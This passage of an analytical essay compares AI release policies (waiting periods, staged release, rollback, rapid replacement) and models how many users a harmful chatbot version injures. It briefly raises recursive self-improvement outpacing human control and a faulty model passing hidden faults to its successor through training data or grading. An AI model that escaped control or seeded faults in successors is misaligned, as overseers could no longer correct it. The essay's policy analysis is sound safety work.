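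The waits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed or adopted have a different purpose. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Amodei also proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create ever stronger successors too fast for people to control. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

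None of these waits is designed to find harms among users, but a wait that began on the day of general release would also give monitoring some time. The table shows the rarest harm for which a provider could expect three reports before the wait ends, assuming 100 million weekly users at release, a six-week half-life and a reporting fraction of 6%.

| Wait | If reports arrive at once | If reporting and analysis take three weeks |
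|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 in 3.6 million user-weeks | None |
| 60 days | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 8 million |
| 90 days | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 12 million |

Even 90 days would be too short to catch the harm from the insecure code, which takes 12 weeks to occur and three more to report and analyse. Fourteen days is enough to replay every known failure, however, and could also stop one way that models inherit faults. A model with an undiscovered fault may pass it to its successor by writing the successor's training data or grading its answers.

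| Measure | Harm found only in the new version | Harm inherited from the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Fewer people are exposed while common harms appear | Little benefit, because people on the old version face the same harm |
| Limits on early use | Prevents harm that needs the restricted feature | Works only if the old version has the same limit |
| Rollback | Removes the harm within about a day | No benefit |
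| Wait before building the next model | More time to find the harm, but no protection for current users | Time to correct the data or methods before the next model is trained |

### Slower release or faster replacement

People who argue for slower development mostly worry about losing control of much more powerful AI. Amodei argues that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely, but that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits are large. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds that Amodei's steps are too small. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, which he thinks must last many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even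 the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry is inadequate.

For ordinary harms to users, a serious counterargument is that a new version reaches most people without any action on their part and can correct faults that nobody has reported yet. OpenAI came close to this argument when it responded to the Wan lawsuit by saying that the version involved is no longer available. The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also supports the argument, if the improvement is real.

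Which side is right depends on whether new versions are safer than the ones they replace. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot every week for a year, everyone switches on release day, and a harmful version injures 1 in 10 million users a week, or ten people. If 6% of injuries are reported, five weeks of use lead to three reports. Reporting delays, analysis and a remedy take four more weeks. The table shows how many people are harmed in the year.

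| New version every | Each version has a new harm | All versions inherit one harm | Only the first version is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 520 | 90 | 60 |
| 13 weeks | 360 | 90 | 90 |
| 26 weeks | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 52 weeks | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Replacing versions every six weeks is the worst policy if every release brings a new harm, because each remedy arrives three weeks after its version is retired. The same policy is the best if successors are free of the harm, because replacement comes sooner than the remedy would. If successors inherit the harm, the release schedule makes no difference as long as the provider keeps investigating after the version is retired and applies the remedy to its successors. If the provider stops investigating when the version is retired, the number harmed at a six-week interval rises from 90 to 520.

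In the replay study, attacks became rarer in Anthropic's later models but more common in each new OpenAI model, so an OpenAI customer who always moved to the newest version would have moved to a more dangerous one twice. A provider can learn which column it is closest to by checking how many of the harms it found in past versions were also in the next one and how many were new. Until it has that record, it is safer to release in stages, keep the old version ready and replay every known failure, because together these give some protection in all three cases.
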